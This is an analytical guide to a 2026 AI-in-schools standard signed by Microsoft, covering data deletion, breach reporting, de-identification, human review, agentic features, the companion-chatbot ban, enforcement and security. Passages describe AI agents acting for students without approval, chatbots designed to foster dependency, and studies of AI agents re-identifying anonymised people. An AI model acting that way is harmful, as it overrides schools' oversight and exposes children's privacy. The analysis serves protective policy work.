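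Erasing a Memory File must be "real and permanent, not just hidden from view". The standard sets no deadline specifically for this erasure. Its deletion deadline starts when the district requests deletion, so it does not clearly apply when a student presses the delete button herself.

### How long deletion takes

The district decides how long the provider keeps the essay. For its own use, the Academy intends to have prompts and replies deleted at the end of each session, unless it chooses a longer period for a specific educational purpose. Some providers offer "zero data retention", under which they store no prompts or replies after the session, so schools that need a record must keep their own.

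Once a district starts a deletion, the provider has up to 180 days to permanently remove the data from the active systems that run the product. The provider must also delete backup copies or make them commercially unrecoverable, on a separate purge cycle of up to 180 days.

The text does not settle whether these two periods run together or in sequence. If the district requests deletion of the essay on 1 July 2027, the possible deadlines are:

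| | If the periods run together | If they run in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active systems | 28 December 2027 | 28 December 2027 |
| Backups | 28 December 2027 | 25 June 2028 |

The longer reading fits how rolling backups usually work. A company regularly copies its active systems, and each copy expires after a set time. If the essay stays on the active systems until the last permitted day, that day's backup may include it, and a 180-day cycle then starts for that copy. However, an addendum requires providers to include backups in their deletion processes, which may support a single deadline. A district can avoid the ambiguity by writing one final date into its agreement.

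These are maximum periods, but there is no fixed limit on how long a provider may keep data that nobody asks it to delete. Principle 10 refers to a maximum retention period "as described in Principle 3", but Principle 3 contains only the deadlines for carrying out a deletion. If a district never sets a retention period, the remaining limit is that the provider may keep data no longer than the service requires. A company could argue that a writing tool with a folder of past work requires keeping the essay for years.

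Several exceptions can also delay deletion. A provider may keep data that the law requires it to preserve or that is under a documented legal hold (an order or instruction to preserve evidence). If the student's parents went to court over custody, her essay might become evidence. The provider may also keep the self-harm alert, and the passage that triggered it, while it still needs them for safety purposes. It must keep audit logs for at least 180 days, so a record that an employee opened the essay could remain after the essay is deleted.

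### What continues after the contract ends

The most important bans have no end date, while other duties expire. The periods come from Principles 9 and 10:

| Duty | How long it continues |
|---|---|
| No training on Covered Data | Permanently |
| No sale of Covered Data | Permanently |
| Letting the district export its data | At least 30 days |
| Deleting data at the district's direction | Two years, or until the provider holds none, whichever is later |
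| Reporting data breaches, under Principle 9 | As long as the provider or a subprocessor holds the data or can access it |
| Reporting data breaches, under Principle 10 | Two years, or until the provider holds none, whichever is earlier |

The two rules on breaches conflict. Suppose the district's contract ends on 30 June 2028, and in September 2030 someone steals a forgotten backup that contains the essay. Principle 9 requires the company to tell the district, but under Principle 10 that duty expired at the end of June. The company would still have to delete the essay if the district asked, but the district might not know that a copy existed.

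Sparks described the duty to report breaches as permanent. That is nearly accurate under Principle 9, since a company that no longer holds any data has none that could be breached, but it does not fit Principle 10. Microsoft's fact sheet says only that the duty continues after the contract ends, which is correct under both principles.

No clause determines which principle prevails. The memorandum's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", favours the longer duty, and any law on breach notification would apply regardless. The problem would usually arise with copies that a provider failed to delete on time, which nobody is monitoring. The simplest solution for a district is to put only Principle 9's wording in its agreement.

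### Can someone trace de-identified data back to a student?

The rules on Telemetry Data assume that a provider can remove the link between data and a person. Sparks questioned this with an example in which one teacher uploads notes on reading support, including a method for students with a particular type of dyslexia. A student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks the AI to help write a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. An AI that combined all three could work out who the child is, what disability she has and what is happening at home.

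Recent experiments support the general concern. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people in anonymised interviews. They generated 822 artificial interviews about work from facts that real people had made public online, so they knew the correct identity in every case. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave the transcripts to 15 language model configurations, 11 of which could search the web. The five best identified the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

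Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one model had already identified the person. One was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and masks names of people, places and organisations. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Presidio could mask names, but it left in the ordinary descriptions of a job, a project and a period of time that together pointed to one person.

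Those percentages do not apply to schoolchildren. Wen and Li based their interviews on people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and they warn against treating the results as an estimate for the general population. Most twelve-year-olds have a much smaller public record, but someone with access to a school's files would not need a public record, because those files already contain plenty of each student's writing.

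Sparks wrote in September that no re-identification study had used student data, but one appeared in November. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, used 10,074 questions that students posted on course forums at a large US public university. They gave a model other posts by 6,231 students and had it rank the students by how likely each was to have written a given post. Its score was about 70 times better than chance. When an AI first rewrote the posts to blur each student's style, the score fell to about 35 times better than chance.

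The score is 1 when the model ranks the true author first, 1/2 when it ranks them second, 1/3 when third, and so on. Random guessing among 6,231 students would score about 0.0015 on average, so 70 times that is still only about 0.1. This means the model put the right student first for at most about one post in ten. It could still considerably shorten a list of thousands of possible writers, and rewriting the text did not remove that risk.

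Both studies dealt with written text, while Telemetry Data consists of technical records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case, using Netflix film ratings, which record what a person watched and when. An AI agent received two ratings from one user, with some of the scores and dates altered, and had to find that user among 1,000 anonymous histories. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method designed for the task, but Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method, at 53.3%. With eight ratings, both AI models succeeded at least 97% of the time.

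A usage log could be matched in a similar way. If only one student at a small school used the writing tool at 10:14 on a Tuesday, anyone who knows the timetable might recognise her in a log without names. Such searches are also becoming cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for an agent that correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They acknowledged that those users, who had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn, were probably easier to find than most.

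The standard handles logs reasonably, because its definition of Telemetry Data depends on whether someone could reasonably link the data to a student. Deleting the student's name is therefore not enough. If the timing still identifies the student, the log is Covered Data, and the company may not train on it or use it for product development. As AI gets better at identifying people, less data should qualify as telemetry. The limits on profiling and training would apply even to a properly de-identified log. Sparks's example involves an essay, teaching notes and a letter, none of which is telemetry. The ban on training covers all three, even without names.

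The provider makes the first judgement about what is reasonably linkable, and the definition contains no express promise that the provider will not try to re-identify anyone. The deletion deadlines apply only to Covered Data, so a company may keep telemetry indefinitely. Theft of telemetry does not count as a "Breach" under the standard, because that term also covers only Covered Data.

The research is a bigger problem for the safety exception, which lets a provider de-identify the self-harm passage instead of deleting it once the passage is no longer needed for safety purposes. The passage is a child's own account of her parents' divorce and her thoughts of hurting herself, and text like that can identify its author even without a name. The training ban would still apply, but the passage could remain on the company's systems. A district can ask for stronger terms than the standard's, and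 it would be sensible to require deletion here.

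## The September 2026 text: what the AI may do, and what families and teachers are told

Principle 4 governs how an AI product behaves, from the help it gives with homework to its response when a child mentions suicide. Principles 7, 8 and 9 mostly cover what a company must tell people about the product and how much control schools have over it. A district can enforce most of these promises once they are in its contract.

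### Decisions and human review

The signed text of the standard, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, bars the AI systems it covers from making decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". A company can meet that requirement by giving a teacher the chance to check a decision, even if the teacher never checks it. This is weaker than the AFT's announcement, which said that under the standard "AI cannot make decisions without human oversight".

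Suppose a reading tool sorts a class into three ability groups every Monday and shows the teacher a "Review" button. If she never presses it, the software has in effect made the decision, and the company has probably still kept its promise. A district could argue that a list of names without reasons does not allow for "meaningful" review, but the standard does not define "meaningful." The alternative, prior approval, is looser still, because Principle 4 does not specify whether each decision needs its own approval. A principal who approves the sorting method in August may have approved every Monday's groups until June.

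Microsoft's fact sheet gives another version: "High-risk decisions require human review." Principle 4 is broader in that it covers all decisions, but it requires only the opportunity for review.

### What the Academy will teach

The strictest list in Principle 4 binds neither companies nor districts. It sets out what the Academy will teach in its courses, namely that educators may not use AI for five purposes, "no exceptions". The provider's own duties overlap with the list only in part:

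| Use of AI | What the Academy will teach | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Never without human review | Allow for review or prior approval |
| Discipline | No automated decisions or recommendations | Allow for review or prior approval of decisions |
| Placement in courses, ability groups or special education | No automated decisions | Allow for review or prior approval |
| Emotional or psychological assessment | Never | Collect no biometric data for emotional inference without the district's written approval |
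| Surveillance to predict behaviour | Never | Do no behavioural tracking without the district's written approval |

A district could therefore adopt the standard and still use software that recommends suspensions. If a principal accepts the recommendation, the software company can say that a person made the decision. The district has not broken any promise either, because the standard places no obligations on districts.

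Teachers who take the Academy's courses will learn that this is wrong, which may have some effect if the Academy reaches its target of 400,000 teachers. But the Academy does not employ them, so it cannot stop them. New York City's ban on grading with AI has more force because it comes from the teachers' employer.

The Academy applies part of the list to products it uses itself. Its form for recording each product's permitted uses comes with four prohibited uses already printed: automated grading without review, disciplinary decisions, companion-style interactions with students, and autonomous actions without approval. Placement and psychological assessment are missing, though the form has space for other entries.

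### Telling students that it is an AI and can be wrong

A provider must show students and teachers when they are dealing with AI. One notice at the start of a session is enough if the user stays in a part of the product clearly labelled as AI. The provider must also notify students, in language suited to their age, that the AI's answers may be incorrect.

The provider must publish a plain-language document explaining how its products generate outputs, what data the models were trained on, and how the products are known to fail. It must update the document whenever a product changes substantially.

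Principle 4 also forbids a company from deliberately building or continuing to run an AI that generates content the company knows is materially false. Ordinary mistakes do not break the rule if the company has reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem. For example, a company does not break the rule if its AI history tutor tells one student that the American Civil War ended in 1867, but it may if teachers keep reporting the same error and it ignores them.

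Districts must be able to turn products on and off by grade, age and type of use, with tighter settings for children under 13. The district keeps the age information and chooses the settings, so a product unsuitable for nine-year-olds stays available to them unless the district turns it off or the company has made it off by default.

### An assistant that can hand in homework

Some AI products can send an email, fill in a form or buy something for the user. The standard calls this an "agentic or action-taking feature", defined as any capability to start, approve, send, change or carry out actions on someone's behalf. The National Academy for AI Instruction uses the same definition in its agreement with Anthropic.

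Principle 4 in the Microsoft agreement has three main rules for these features:

- Schools must be able to turn them off for students.
- If a feature acts for students outside the provider's own systems, with consequences there, it must be off by default. Only an authorised administrator can turn it on.
- "Any such capability" needs the district's explicit approval, limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and a complete log.

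Suppose the seventh-grader from the earlier example has an assistant in her school account. Late one evening she asks it to finish her essay, hand it in and email her teacher to say she was ill. The rules treat each step differently:

| Step | Does the AI take an action? | Default setting for students |
|---|---|---|
| Write the last two paragraphs | No, it only generates text | These rules do not apply |
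| Draft an email that she sends herself | No, it only generates text | These rules do not apply |
| Submit the essay to another company's homework platform | Yes, outside the provider's systems | Off |
| Submit the essay in the provider's own classroom software | Yes, inside the provider's systems | Unclear |
| Email the teacher through the provider's own mail service | Yes, probably inside the provider's systems | Unclear |

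Principle 4 lists sending messages and submitting work among its examples of actions, but the off-by-default rule applies only outside "the boundary of the AI Provider's systems". The standard does not define that boundary, so it could often be unclear whether the rule applies. Microsoft, for example, sells schools email and classroom software as well as AI, so a student's message to her teacher may never leave Microsoft's systems.

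The third rule closes the gap if "any such capability" means every action-taking feature, because the assistant could then do neither of the last two things until the district approves. If the phrase covers only the external features, the company could ship the assistant with both turned on. The memorandum's guiding principle of protecting students when in doubt supports the first reading. A district can remove the ambiguity by requiring in its contract that every action-taking feature stay off for students until an administrator enables it.

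If an administrator does enable submission, limited permissions might let the assistant hand in assignments but not send emails or change account settings. The log should then show that the assistant submitted the essay, and when. Principle 4 does not specify whether "appropriate" human oversight means that the student has to press a confirmation button or that a teacher has to approve the submission, which are very different safeguards.

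None of this stops the AI from writing a student's essay. The best available control is a product setting. Microsoft's Study and Learn agent, available to students aged 13 and over, encourages them to work through a problem before it gives them an answer. Microsoft leaves its Copilot Chat off by default for K-12 students. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reports that administrators can restrict students to Study and Learn. The restriction blocks Copilot's general-purpose features and also applies to Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. The standard requires providers to offer on-off controls, but not a mode that withholds answers.

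The off-by-default rule also covers only actions on behalf of students. An agent that rewrites a teacher's lesson plan overnight or emails 30 parents in her name would need at most the district's approval under the third rule.

### The ban on companion chatbots

Principle 4 forbids providers to offer "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" that are designed to do any of the following:

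- foster emotional attachment or dependency
- keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires
- simulate friendship
- encourage users to disclose sensitive information

The ban in Principle 4 is one of the strongest rules in the standard in that it protects every user in the district, including teachers, has no age limit, and doesn't let districts approve exceptions. Principle 2 does let districts approve exceptions for location tracking and biometrics. Weingarten's proposal in May would have kept social companions from students only until they were at least 16.

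Principle 4's weakness is that it depends on what the company designed a feature to do. A lonely student may come to treat a cheerful AI maths tutor as her best friend, and the company would not be in breach unless it had designed the tutor for that purpose. A district that suspected it had would need evidence such as internal documents or test results. The safety exception in Principle 1 makes the provider prove that it followed the rules, but Principle 4 does not.

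Some products would be hard to classify. A tutor that offers another quiz after every task keeps students engaged, but it may not be "companion-style". A wellbeing chatbot that asks students each morning how things are at home is more likely to break the rule, because its purpose is to get them to share sensitive information. Sparks described the banned chatbots as ones that simulate human relationships and provide continuous social or emotional support. The ban applies only if the feature has one of the listed aims, so support alone would not trigger it.

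Teachers seem to draw the line in roughly the same place. Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI*, which is based on the experience of teachers in Alberta, Canada, found that they valued AI for narrow tasks such as translating texts and planning lessons, but were overwhelmingly concerned about systems that respond emotionally and resemble a companion or school counsellor.

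### How many children confide in chatbots

Nearly two-thirds of American teens and tweens use AI chatbots, according to a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, NPR). Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, rising to nearly three-quarters by age 13. Most children said they used chatbots for help with homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

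The way children used chatbots was also linked to their mental health. This link is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that chatbots cause the problems. Talking to a chatbot may make some children feel worse, and others may start talking to one because they already feel bad. The figure for younger children also combines ordinary chatbots with companions, so it can't be used to tell how many of them used a product built to simulate friendship.

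A second survey asked about using chatbots for mental-health advice. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, an app company's guide for parents, cites the results from the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. In late 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for such advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one. Together, the percentages imply that about one in eight people in that age group had done so without telling anyone. The rate among schoolchildren may be different, since the age group includes adults. The percentages don't measure whether the advice helped or did harm.

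The companion ban addresses only part of this. Children use chatbots for schoolwork and for comfort, and can use the same product for both. The ban prevents a company from designing a school product to encourage students to confide in it, but students may still do so. It also does not affect the chatbots students use at home through their own accounts.

### Self-harm and violence

If most young people who ask a chatbot for mental-health advice tell nobody, the quality of the chatbot's response matters a great deal. Principle 4 is vague about how good that response must be. It requires the provider to "evaluate risk mitigations" for self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse, violence and other high-risk topics, and to include crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence in the evaluation.

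Principle 4 requires the provider to evaluate its safeguards, which is weaker than requiring safeguards that work. It does not specify what a crisis protocol should contain, such as whether the AI must give a helpline number or whether anyone at the school must hear about the crisis. It also doesn't require the provider to publish the results of its evaluation. The Academy's privacy officer has to review these protocols before the Academy uses a product with live data, and again every year. A district that wants the same assurance should ask to see the protocols before it gives students a product.

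Safety features that detect bullying, self-harm, abuse or threats may be on by default. But they may not independently take an action with outside consequences unless a person reviews it or the district has approved the controls. A district could, for example, approve automatic emails to a school counsellor in advance.

Without that approval, someone has to look at the alert first, and nobody may be available on a Saturday night. But a filter might also react to a student quoting Hamlet's speech about suicide, and a system that then contacted the police by itself could do real damage. It seems reasonable to let districts decide, as long as they know they have to.

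Microsoft has been more specific about its consumer products. Jackson and Benn (2026), both Microsoft executives, write in *Safe Participation Framework* that the public version of Copilot directs users to crisis support when it detects a risk of self-harm, reminds them to take breaks and has guardrails against delusional outputs. Children under 13 may not use it. Jackson and Benn give no figures on how well these protections work, and the standard does not require school products to have any of them.

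### What families can find out

Within 90 days of signing, a provider must produce a plain-language guide to its educational products that explains what the main features do, which ones are on by default and what administrators can control. The provider must also write answers to common questions about privacy, safety and responsible use. It must show drafts of these materials to the Academy and consider the Academy's feedback in good faith. It must then put the finished materials on a public website, send them to its US education customers and hold webinars about them. The provider and the Academy review the materials every year.

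Microsoft's 90 days ran until 6 December 2026. The company published its guide, *Understanding AI for Schools*, on 2 December, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*. Justin Spelhaug, who heads the Microsoft division that works with schools, wrote that the standard's principles were "commitments schools can hold us to", THE Journal reported.

That is true of most of the standard but not of the guide. Under Principle 7, the materials are not "product warranties, service commitments, or representations", and no third party may rely on or enforce the section that requires them. If the guide listed a feature as off by default and a parent found it on, neither she nor the district could use Principle 7 to hold Microsoft to the guide. They would need another basis, such as the rule on action-taking features or a consumer protection law. Only the Academy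 can complain that a guide is late or inadequate, and it must use the standard's own procedure for fixing breaches.

Principle 7 is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", but it gives parents no right to give or refuse consent to their child's use of AI. The consent rules are in Principle 2 and cover only children under 13, for whom the law already requires parental consent. Parents who do not want their 15-year-old to use an AI tutor have to persuade the school.

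A family with a question about its own child will usually have to ask the school too. A provider that acts as a controller must give families a clear way to ask how it uses AI, request information about their child's data and raise concerns. A processor only has to give the district reasonable help in answering, for example through an administrator portal. Microsoft describes itself as a processor, so the "plain-language answers" that the AFT promises from companies will, in its case, mainly be a general guide.

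Students, educators and families have one direct channel to providers. Principle 8 requires every provider to have a clear process that all three groups can use to report bias, accessibility failures or harm, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" and told Keierleber that they failed to address AI's effects on students' well-being and learning. Her criticism is unfair on well-being, given the companion ban, but she has a point about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product helps students learn.

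### Does the product work equally well for every student?

Principle 8 requires providers to build accessibility into their products. Students must be able to use them with a screen reader or with only a keyboard, have text read aloud, and dictate answers. Audio and video must have captions, and students learning English must have translation support.

Providers must also test their tools on diverse groups of students. If a tool performs materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners, the provider may not deploy it "without disclosing known limitations and presenting a remediation plan". A writing tool that gives English learners poorer feedback can still go into classrooms if the company discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it. The standard sets no deadline for the fix and doesn't define "materially worse" with a threshold. The Academy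 may withhold approval or suspend use until it has seen the evidence.

The privacy rules make this testing harder. The most direct way to check whether a tool treats English learners unfairly would be to compare the feedback that real students received. But Principle 1 bans providers from benchmarking models on student data, even after removing the names. A company can instead use public or licensed datasets, properly authorised research or invented essays. Invented essays may not contain the mistakes that real twelve-year-olds make, so a tool could pass the test and still be unfair in the classroom. The standard puts privacy first here, which will make some unfairness harder to detect.

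Principle 8 also prevents companies from selling upgrades to individual students within a school's subscription. Everyone in the district gets all the features the district has paid for. A richer district can still buy a better product than its neighbour.

The most ambitious promise in Principle 8 is an independent study. Within 12 months, presumably by September 2027 in Microsoft's case, the provider must fund a peer-reviewed analysis of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. These conditions protect the researchers:

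- The Academy or an independent academic institution selects them.
- They control the questions, methods, findings and publication.
- The provider's own data scientists may advise, but the company may not edit, delay or suppress the work, or remove a researcher.

These are good terms for company-funded research. The study would still fail the test Weingarten set in May for her own research consortium, because the industry under study pays for it. The Academy depends on Microsoft's money too, so it would be better for an independent university to select the researchers.

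The promise is also loosely worded. The 12-month limit applies to funding the study, so publication could come much later. There is no minimum budget. The study must cover "AI products used in schools", but it need not look closely at the funding company's own products. As with the family guide, no district, family or other third party may enforce the promise. If the money never arrives, only the Academy and the AFT can object, again through the standard's own procedure. Microsoft's fact sheet therefore wrongly counts the family guides and the study among its ten "contractually enforceable protections for schools".

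### New features and the right to leave

Software companies can add AI features to a product long after a school has bought it. Principle 9 opens with the claim that "Educators, not vendors" decide how the products evolve in classrooms. In practice it gives this power to district administrators, and individual teachers have no right to refuse a new feature.

Principle 9 applies to features that collect new data, process data in new ways or act autonomously, and to material changes in how the AI operates. A provider may not activate any of these without giving notice and letting the district manage the settings. However, new features do not have to start switched off. Except where the rules on action-taking features for students apply, a provider could announce a feature and turn it on the same day, leaving an administrator to find the notice and turn the feature off.

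The provider may give notice by email, through an administrator portal or on a website, on the timetable set in the district's existing contracts. In its checklist, the Academy tells staff to confirm the process for "required 30-day notices", but Principle 9 contains no 30-day period. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft. A district that wants 30 days' notice would need to put that in its own agreement.

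A subscription's data protection terms must stay the same until it ends, unless the data agreement makes an exception. A district that dislikes a change can then take its data and leave. The provider may not create technical, contractual or other barriers that make switching to another company materially harder or more expensive.

Google is the leading supplier of education technology in US schools. In a recent dispute with school districts, it said that schools could not switch off its AI features and keep Google search, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate, Keierleber reported. Google has not signed the standard, and signing would not have settled the dispute, because general-purpose search does not count as an educational product. If a signatory set the same condition for an educational product, the district could argue that it no longer had real control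 over the settings. But Principle 9 does not expressly forbid companies from penalising districts that switch a feature off.

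## The September 2026 text: enforcement, audits and security

The National Academy for AI Instruction, which published the text, can enforce the standard against a provider because the Academy signed it. A school district can also enforce it if the district has written the protections into its own agreement with the company. Under Principle 5, a district can end its contract, while the Academy can demand a repair, remove the company from the standard and tell the public why. Either can seek damages or a court order.

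### What a district can do

Once the protections are in a district's agreement, a company that breaks them breaches its contract with the district. Under Principle 5, the district may seek damages, and it may end the agreement if the company fails to fix a material (serious) breach.

The standard sets no amount for damages and no deadline for the repair, so both depend on the district's agreement. If the existing licence caps what the company can owe, the cap may still apply, because the district has only the remedies "available under its agreement" or under the law. A district can ask for a higher cap and a fixed repair period, such as 30 days, when it adds the terms.

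In the AFT press release, Mulgrew said the standard lets districts end agreements and seek damages from "bad actors who break the rules". This is true for districts that adopt the terms, but a company that breaks a rule and promptly fixes the problem will probably keep its contract.

A district can also cancel a product over a new subcontractor, even if there has been no violation. The provider must publish a list of the subcontractors that handle Covered Data and let districts sign up for advance notice of new ones. A district with a legitimate privacy, security or compliance concern can object, and the provider must try in good faith to resolve it. If the district still does not approve, it can cancel the affected product without a penalty by giving written notice before the notice period ends.

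### What the Academy can do

The Academy's procedure has more steps:

1. The Academy alleges a violation, and the two sides discuss in good faith how to put it right.
2. The provider must fix the violation within a reasonable period. What is reasonable depends on how complex the problem is, how much risk it creates and how long the company needs to carry out and test the repair.
3. If the two sides disagree about whether there was a violation, how long the repair should take or whether it worked, they must refer the dispute to senior representatives.
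4. If a serious or repeated violation remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke the provider's participation in the standard.
5. The provider must immediately stop claiming to participate.
6. The Academy or the AFT may announce the revocation, with its date and a general description of the reason. The provider gets at least five business days to comment on the draft, unless the public needs to know sooner to prevent serious ongoing harm.
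7. The provider must report the termination on its own public "trust page" and include the union's statements there.

Some problems take months to fix, but the repair period has no maximum length. If a provider has started work and is "diligently pursuing" it, the Academy cannot take away its place merely because the work is unfinished.

The provider can comment during the five days but cannot veto the announcement. A stricter limit bars the union from presenting a disputed matter as settled. If Microsoft denied breaking a rule, the union could announce that it had removed the company but would have to leave open whether the company was at fault.

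On revocation, the provider loses what the preamble calls a "seal of excellence". Revocation does not cancel any district's contract, and protections already in those contracts remain in force. Microsoft writes in its fact sheet that providers "fix violations, or AI use is paused or ended". This is misleading because the Academy can pause its own use of a product, but only a district can stop using the product in its schools.

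The quickest remedy is a court order. The Academy, the AFT or a district can ask a judge for one without waiting for the repair process if that is reasonably necessary to stop serious ongoing harm, unlawful use of data or prohibited AI training. The Academy may also claim damages, but it would probably have lost little money itself if a company mishandled students' data.

A provider must comply with the ten principles only in the products it supplies to customers that have opted in, so the Academy probably cannot enforce the terms on behalf of a district that has not adopted them.

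### Example: a leak of students' prompts

Suppose a district has added the terms to its contract for the AI writing tool. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer at the company notices that a subcontractor's account has copied a file of prompts from a middle school. The file includes the seventh-grader's essay about her parents' divorce. Nobody knows yet who used the account.

The company has 72 hours from the moment it reasonably suspects a leak, so it must tell the district by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. It can base the first notice on incomplete facts but must say what it is still investigating. It sends updates as it learns more, and it must cooperate with any regulator.

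Principle 5 does not require the company to tell the girl's parents or her teacher. The district decides what to tell them, subject to any state law on data breaches. The company doesn't have to notify the Academy either, unless the leak affects the Academy as a customer. The Academy might first read about the leak on the company's trust page. That page has to list known security incidents affecting education customers, but the company may update it as rarely as once a quarter.

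The standard defines a "Breach" as unauthorised access to Covered Data, or its unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction. A company that followed every security rule could still suffer one without breaking its contract, and the district might then have no claim. But the investigation might find that the subcontractor's account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone. Not having it violates Principle 6, and the company is responsible for its subcontractors.

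The possible remedies are then:

| Remedy | Who can use it | When it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a repair | District or Academy | The account is still insecure |
| End the agreement | District | The violation is serious and the company does not fix it |
| Damages | District, or the Academy for its own losses | The district has spent money on investigators and letters to families |
| Court order | District, Academy or AFT | The copied file is still online, or the account is still open |
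| Revocation and public announcement | Academy or AFT | The violation is serious or repeated, and talks have failed |

If the company secures every account by Friday, the district may be unable to end the agreement, even though a stranger still has the essay. Principle 5 requires a cure only for a "remediable" breach, and the district could argue that nobody can remedy a leak of that kind, but the standard does not settle the point.

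If the company instead does nothing and the talks fail, the Academy might decide on Monday 3 May to revoke the company's participation and send it a draft announcement that day. The company would have five business days to comment, so the Academy could make the announcement public on 10 May at the earliest, ten weeks after the engineer noticed the leak.

### What teachers and parents get

The standard gives teachers and parents no way to enforce it themselves. In the leak example, the parties would be in these positions:

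| | Notice of the leak | Evidence about security | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the terms | Within 72 hours | Information on its own data, including storage location and subcontractors | End the agreement, seek damages or a court order |
| Academy | Within 72 hours, but only if the leak affects it as a customer | Audit reports, test results and security plans | Demand a repair, revoke, announce, seek damages or a court order |
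| Teacher | From the district, if at all | Public trust page | Report harm to the company, or ask the district or union to act |
| Parent | From the district, if at all | Public trust page | Report harm to the company, ask the district to act, or use existing legal rights |

The text defines "Academy" to include the institution's "students, educators, staff, and administrators", so a teacher taking one of its courses could claim to be part of the Academy and entitled to enforce the standard. The parties almost certainly did not intend to give teachers that right.

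The provider must defend the Academy and the AFT if a district, or a student or teacher who used the product, sues them over harm arising directly from its use. It must also pay any damages in a final judgment and any settlement it approves. In return, the union must report the claim promptly, help with the case and let the provider control the defence and the settlement.

Such clauses are common in commercial contracts, and a union would take a real risk by endorsing AI products without one. But suppose the seventh-grader sues both the company and the AFT over her leaked essay. The company's lawyers would control the AFT's defence while the AFT might be deciding whether to revoke the company's participation. The AFT's best argument might be that the company was to blame, but the company would have little reason to make that argument. The clause does not protect districts, so if she also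 sued a district, it would have to rely on its own agreement.

### Security rules

Principle 6 sets the general security duties, and Addendum B adds technical minimums:

- **Encryption.** The provider must encrypt stored data with AES-256 or an equivalent, and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or a later version. These are widely used methods of making data unreadable without a key. The provider must change the keys at least once a year and store them apart from the data. The same rules apply to backups.
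- **Access.** Employees may see only the data that their jobs require, and must use multi-factor authentication. Database administrators need a further check. When an employee leaves, the company must cut off access within 24 hours.
- **Logs.** The provider must record who opened Covered Data, when, and what they did with it. It must keep these records for at least 180 days.
- **Testing.** Outside experts must try to break into the system at least once a year, in what is called a penetration test. The provider must fix critical and high-severity flaws within 30 days of finding them and medium ones within 90 days.
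- **Preparation.** The provider must have a tested plan for responding to incidents, and a programme through which outside researchers can report flaws.

These rules are much easier to check than a duty to act within a "reasonable" time, but some are still fairly lenient. Thirty days is a long time to leave a critical flaw open in a system that holds children's essays. Testing twice a year is only "strongly preferred" for systems used by children under 13. Logs need only be kept for 180 days, so if the account in the leak example had been copying prompts since August 2026, the records of the earliest copying might be gone by March.

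The main text is less strict about encryption than Addendum B. Principle 6 calls for standard cryptographic methods "where encryption is applicable", while the addendum makes encryption a minimum requirement for every provider. The stricter rule should prevail, because the addendum does not allow providers to fall below it. A district can avoid the ambiguity by copying the addendum's wording into its agreement. It should also replace "the Academy" with its own name, since the addendum gives the Academy the right to search the logs and see a summary of each penetration test.

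According to Gioino, the standard subjects Microsoft to yearly certification duties, "audit rights" and a set deadline for repairing security problems. The text does contain annual requirements, but its set deadlines cover flaws found in penetration tests, not violations in general. The term "audit rights" somewhat overstates the access granted. The Academy can read reports by auditors the company hires and inspect certain records, but neither the Academy nor a district has an express right to send in its own auditor.

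### What the required certificates cover

Principle 5 requires a provider to hold five certificates or, in most cases, to be working towards any that it lacks. The fifth, the federal authorization, is necessary only where a particular customer, deployment or use requires it. Addendum B lists Microsoft's status when it signed:

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Microsoft's listed status |
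|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's controls were well designed and worked over a set period | Renewed 30 September 2025 for Microsoft 365 |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | Expires 28 July 2027 for Microsoft 365 |
| ISO 27701 | How the company manages personal data | Expires 28 July 2027 for Microsoft 365 |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI and its risks | Target date of 31 December 2027 |
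| FedRAMP Moderate | Security information that federal agencies need before using a cloud service | "Not available for Microsoft Education Products" |

SOC 2 is the most detailed check on whether security worked in practice. According to Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview*, an independent accounting firm examines Office 365's security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy for each October-to-September year and usually reports a few months later.

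Between audit reports, Microsoft issues "bridge letters" vouching for its own performance. Addendum B lists one that runs through August 2026. When Smith signed in September, the latest independent evidence probably covered the year ending 30 September 2025, and Microsoft's own assurances covered the next 11 months. This gap is normal with yearly audits, but the word "renewed" could lead a school to think that someone outside the company had checked more recently.

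A district with an Office 365 subscription can download the SOC 2 reports itself. It should check which products the reports cover and what exceptions the auditor found, since most examinations produce some. Microsoft's list of services in scope, which is not exhaustive, includes Teams, Forms and School Data Sync but not its Study and Learn agent.

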